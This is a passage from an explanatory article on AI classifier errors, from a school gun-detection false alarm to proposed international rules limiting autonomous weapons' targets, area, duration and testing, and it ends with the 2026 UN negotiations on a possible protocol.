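There is very little evidence about how many shootings the system prevents, so it is hard to judge whether the false alarms are worth it. Julian Jones, a county councilman, said that the school system and the police had shown him examples of Omnilert capturing information that "helped prevent bad outcomes". The joint statement that quotes him does not describe any of these examples. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in places such as schools.

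The county still uses Omnilert in all its schools, a spokeswoman said in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The students have asked the court to bar the county from using the system until the school system improves its training and protocols. Those changes could make a cancelled alert less likely to reach the police, but they would not make the classifier flag fewer crisp bags.

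## Limits on what a weapon may treat as a target

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention, so there may be no chance to cancel a mistake, as there is when a school's gun detection system raises a mistaken alert. Several organisations therefore want international law to limit what these weapons may attack, and where and for how long they may search. The ICRC and Article 36 have published detailed proposals. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

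The ICRC's proposals cover simple sensor weapons as well as those with AI, but not software that recommends targets to people. They would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, where the missiles flew to a building already on a target list.

### Only objects that are military by nature

The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their legal status is the least likely to change before the strike. It reports that armies already use most autonomous weapons against such objects, usually where there are no civilians.

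This rule restricts the targets a weapon is intended to attack, not what its classifier has learned, so a weapon designed to attack only tanks complies even if its classifier also flags bulldozers. The ICRC separately considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without knowing what else might trigger it. Neither rule would stop a weapon from striking a tank whose crew had just surrendered.

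Armies would have to give up autonomous attacks on trucks that carry ammunition. A person could still pick out one truck and fire a missile that locks on to it, because the ICRC does not count such a missile as autonomous.

### No target profiles of people

All three organisations want to ban weapons that select people as targets. One reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds, and a sensor may miss the change. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

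The other reason is moral. Automated Decision Research's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) argues that reducing people to data and using force against them on that basis deprives them of dignity. A more accurate classifier would weaken the practical objection but not the moral one.

If states reject a full ban, Article 36 wants them to at least prohibit target profiles based on age, race, gender or other social identities, including profiles that come to rely on these identities unintentionally. A classifier could easily do this by learning a shortcut. Article 36 also recalls a 2012 press report that the US government counted all military-age men killed in a strike zone as combatants unless evidence later cleared them. An aide to the president called this a "wild oversimplification". Article 36 is concerned that officials who classify the dead this way might accept a target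 profile that classifies people the same way.

A ban on weapons that target people would not protect people inside vehicles, or people who happen to match a profile meant for objects. Article 36 cites research for the charity Landmine Action, which found that a skipping child can press down with more than the 150 kilograms that commonly sets off an anti-vehicle mine. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", which would probably not include such a mine.

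### Limits on area, time and the presence of civilians

Users can reduce the number of wrong attacks by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. If a weapon wrongly attacks a share *f* of the civilian vehicles it encounters, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack among *N* vehicles is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

Suppose a weapon has a 0.1% chance (*f*) of wrongly attacking each civilian vehicle that passes, and 50 pass every hour. The chance of at least one wrong attack is about 10% over two hours, 70% over a day and more than 99.9% over a week. A shorter mission also leaves less time for the weather, the traffic or an object's use to change.

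The ICRC wants limits on area, duration and the number of strikes, but does not propose figures. Article 36 would require limits that allow commanders to fulfil their legal duties, and suspects that any fixed number of strikes would be somewhat arbitrary. States have agreed on a numerical limit before, in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts some weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object.

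The ICRC would also allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Article 36 proposes a narrower rule for weapons whose target profiles match both civilian and military objects. It would forbid their use where the two are mixed, or require armies to keep civilians out. A treaty already requires fences and guards around certain minefields. But fences decay and guards may flee, and Article 36 warns that such rules can shift the burden of staying away onto civilians. Keeping civilians out also does not protect soldiers who surrender.

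Where feasible, the ICRC wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. This could stop some wrong attacks, but only if the operator notices the mistake before the weapon fires.

### Profiles that users can understand

Since a classifier may rely on patterns nobody has noticed, the ICRC would ban weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. It compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". Article 36 expects a commander to know which objects will trigger an attack, including unintended ones, but not the exact sensor values that trigger it.

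This rule could be strict or lenient, depending on what counts as understanding. If users must know which features the classifier relies on, few current image classifiers would qualify, given the weaknesses of heat maps and concept tests. If users only need to predict how often it makes each type of error, thorough testing might be enough, even if nobody could explain individual errors. The ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects, which suggests the more lenient reading, but it also lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable.

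### No changes after activation

Article 36 would prohibit target profiles that change while the weapon is in use. A classifier that kept learning after testing could acquire a new shortcut, and its test results would no longer describe it. Armies could still change profiles between uses if they approved the new ones and the commander understood them.

The advocacy group Article 36 argues that military lawyers would undermine the purpose of a legal review if they gave advance approval to a weapon's ability to learn, because what a weapon treats as a target is central to judging it. The ICRC wants a new review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets.

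A fixed target profile doesn't help when circumstances change during a mission, for example if a neighbouring country changes sides. Short missions and a way to recall the weapon would help more.

### Tests in the conditions of use

Accuracy can fall sharply when the viewpoint, weather or sensor changes. The ICRC therefore says that a legal review must cover the normal or expected circumstances of use, and that users must know whether darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect the weapon. The advocacy group Article 36 wants testers to establish what triggers a weapon besides its intended targets.

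Such tests could require a lot of data. If a weapon attacks none of the *n* civilian vehicles in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of wrong attacks is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 vehicles with no mistakes. Repeating this for each of the 120 combinations of light, weather, angle and distance mentioned earlier would take about 360,000 vehicles.

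Limits on use make testing more practical. If an army uses the weapon only by day and in clear weather, it has fewer conditions to test. It could also combine results from different conditions, but only by assuming that the weapon performs similarly in all of them. An enemy can also invent new camouflage after the tests. Each state conducts its own legal reviews, so other states may have no way to check them.

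### The American directive

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It relies more on testing and senior approval than on limits on what a weapon may attack.

| Subject | Proposed international rule | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Only those that are military by nature | No such limit |
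| People | No weapons that select people | No ban, but normally senior approval |
| Area and time | Limits on both, and no civilians present | The weapon must stay within the time and area its users intend, or else stop or ask an operator |
| Understanding | Users can predict and explain the effects | Trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| Changes | None during use | New tests after changes to the system |
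| Testing | Expected conditions and unintended objects | Realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures |

Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it is used in the field. The directive exempts some supervised defences against sudden attacks, such as systems that protect a ship from missiles, but only if they select objects, not people, as targets. It therefore treats weapons that select people as riskier but does not prohibit them.

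A readily understandable control panel does not show which features a classifier uses, so this requirement is weaker than the ICRC's. The testing requirement is fairly close to the proposed rule. But the directive is one department's policy, which the department can change or waive, while a treaty would bind every state that joined it.

### The argument that machines may do better

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that many critics of autonomous weapons wrongly compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels compassion. Real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and have the biases that psychologists find in everyone. Heller and Lena Trabucco also argued in 2022 that machines may come to distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do.

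Heller is right that a machine's error rate means little unless it is compared with the human rate. If soldiers wrongly shot 4% of the civilians they encountered and a machine shot 2%, banning the machine could lead to more civilian deaths. But if the army used the machine in three times as many encounters with civilians, it would shoot 50% more of them than the soldiers had, despite its lower error rate. Identical copies of a classifier can also repeat the same mistake across a whole front, while soldiers' mistakes vary more.

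The ICRC argues that the law places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that they cannot delegate their judgement of whether an attack is lawful to a machine. This argument would still apply to a machine that made fewer mistakes than people, but it does not show that civilians would be safer without the machine.

An experiment could settle much of the factual dispute. Soldiers and machines would judge the same staged scenes, including people surrendering, wounded soldiers and civilians carrying tools that resemble weapons. They would have the same sensor data and time to decide, and the researchers would know each person's status from the script. Another group of soldiers would judge the scenes with the machine's advice, because an army can use a classifier without letting it fire. The researchers should count wrongful attacks and missed targets separately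 for each group.

Each group would need to judge about 1,140 civilians to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 2% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The soldiers would also have to be tired and under stress, or the experiment would recreate the idealised soldier Heller objects to. Existing comparisons of object recognition, including the reported figures for Maven, do not measure whether anyone can recognise surrender.

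### Marking what a weapon must spare

Some researchers want weapons to recognise protected people and things as well as targets. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed in 2018 that weapons should hold fire when they detect protected symbols, such as the red cross, or signs of surrender. An emblem designed for machines could make this easier. It might be a pattern visible in infrared, or a radio signal with a digital signature that proves who issued it.

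An emblem can add information about a vehicle's role to the sensor data. An ambulance and a troop carrier may have the same shape, but a classifier could distinguish them if one carries a mark. The sensor data on the 100 identical trucks lacked this kind of information.

Article 36 sees dangers in profiles that define what a weapon should not attack. A system that looks for emblems could weaken the legal presumption of civilian status by putting the burden on civilians to identify themselves, although a family without an emblem deserves the same protection as one with it. Commanders might also trust the system and attack in places they would otherwise have avoided. Article 36 therefore suggests that they should not count on such a system when estimating the harm to civilians. It is less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire, because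 that situation is easier to control.

An enemy could also misuse the emblem. Suppose an area contains 10 ambulances, all marked, and 90 tanks. If nine tank crews copy the emblem, 10 of the 19 marked vehicles (53%) are ambulances. If 45 crews copy it, the share falls to 18%. The law forbids such use of the red cross, but commanders who expected cheating might program their weapons to ignore the emblem, which would leave the real ambulances unprotected.

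A digital signature would make the emblem harder to forge, but it would not prove that an ambulance was still carrying patients instead of ammunition. A radio emblem could also help an attacker find hospitals.

### The negotiations of 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UN disarmament office [UNODA], 2026, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that 128 countries agreed.

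The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the report at a preparatory meeting, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report affirms that the law of war applies, requires human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. His summary did not mention a ban on weapons that select people as targets or a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

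The experts also agreed on a working description of the weapons. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In an automatic UN transcript of the final session, the chair explains that the agreed description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that receives a class of targets and itself determines which objects to attack. The chair distinguished this from a specific group that the users have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. The description therefore depends on much the same distinction as that between a target profile and a chosen object.

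States disagreed about what should follow. At the UN preparatory meeting, Austria said that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions, but it still wanted to use the text to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. According to the UN transcript, Turkey had told the experts' final session that their work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should require states to share training data. Without that data, outsiders would find it harder to check a classifier's labels or look for shortcuts it may have learned.

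Most of the pressure was for binding rules. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Anews. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked the November review conference to allow one year for negotiating a protocol.

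The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to work on an instrument for another two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". It cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which said most countries supported a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one.

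Anews reports that the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a binding protocol even if nearly all the others want it.
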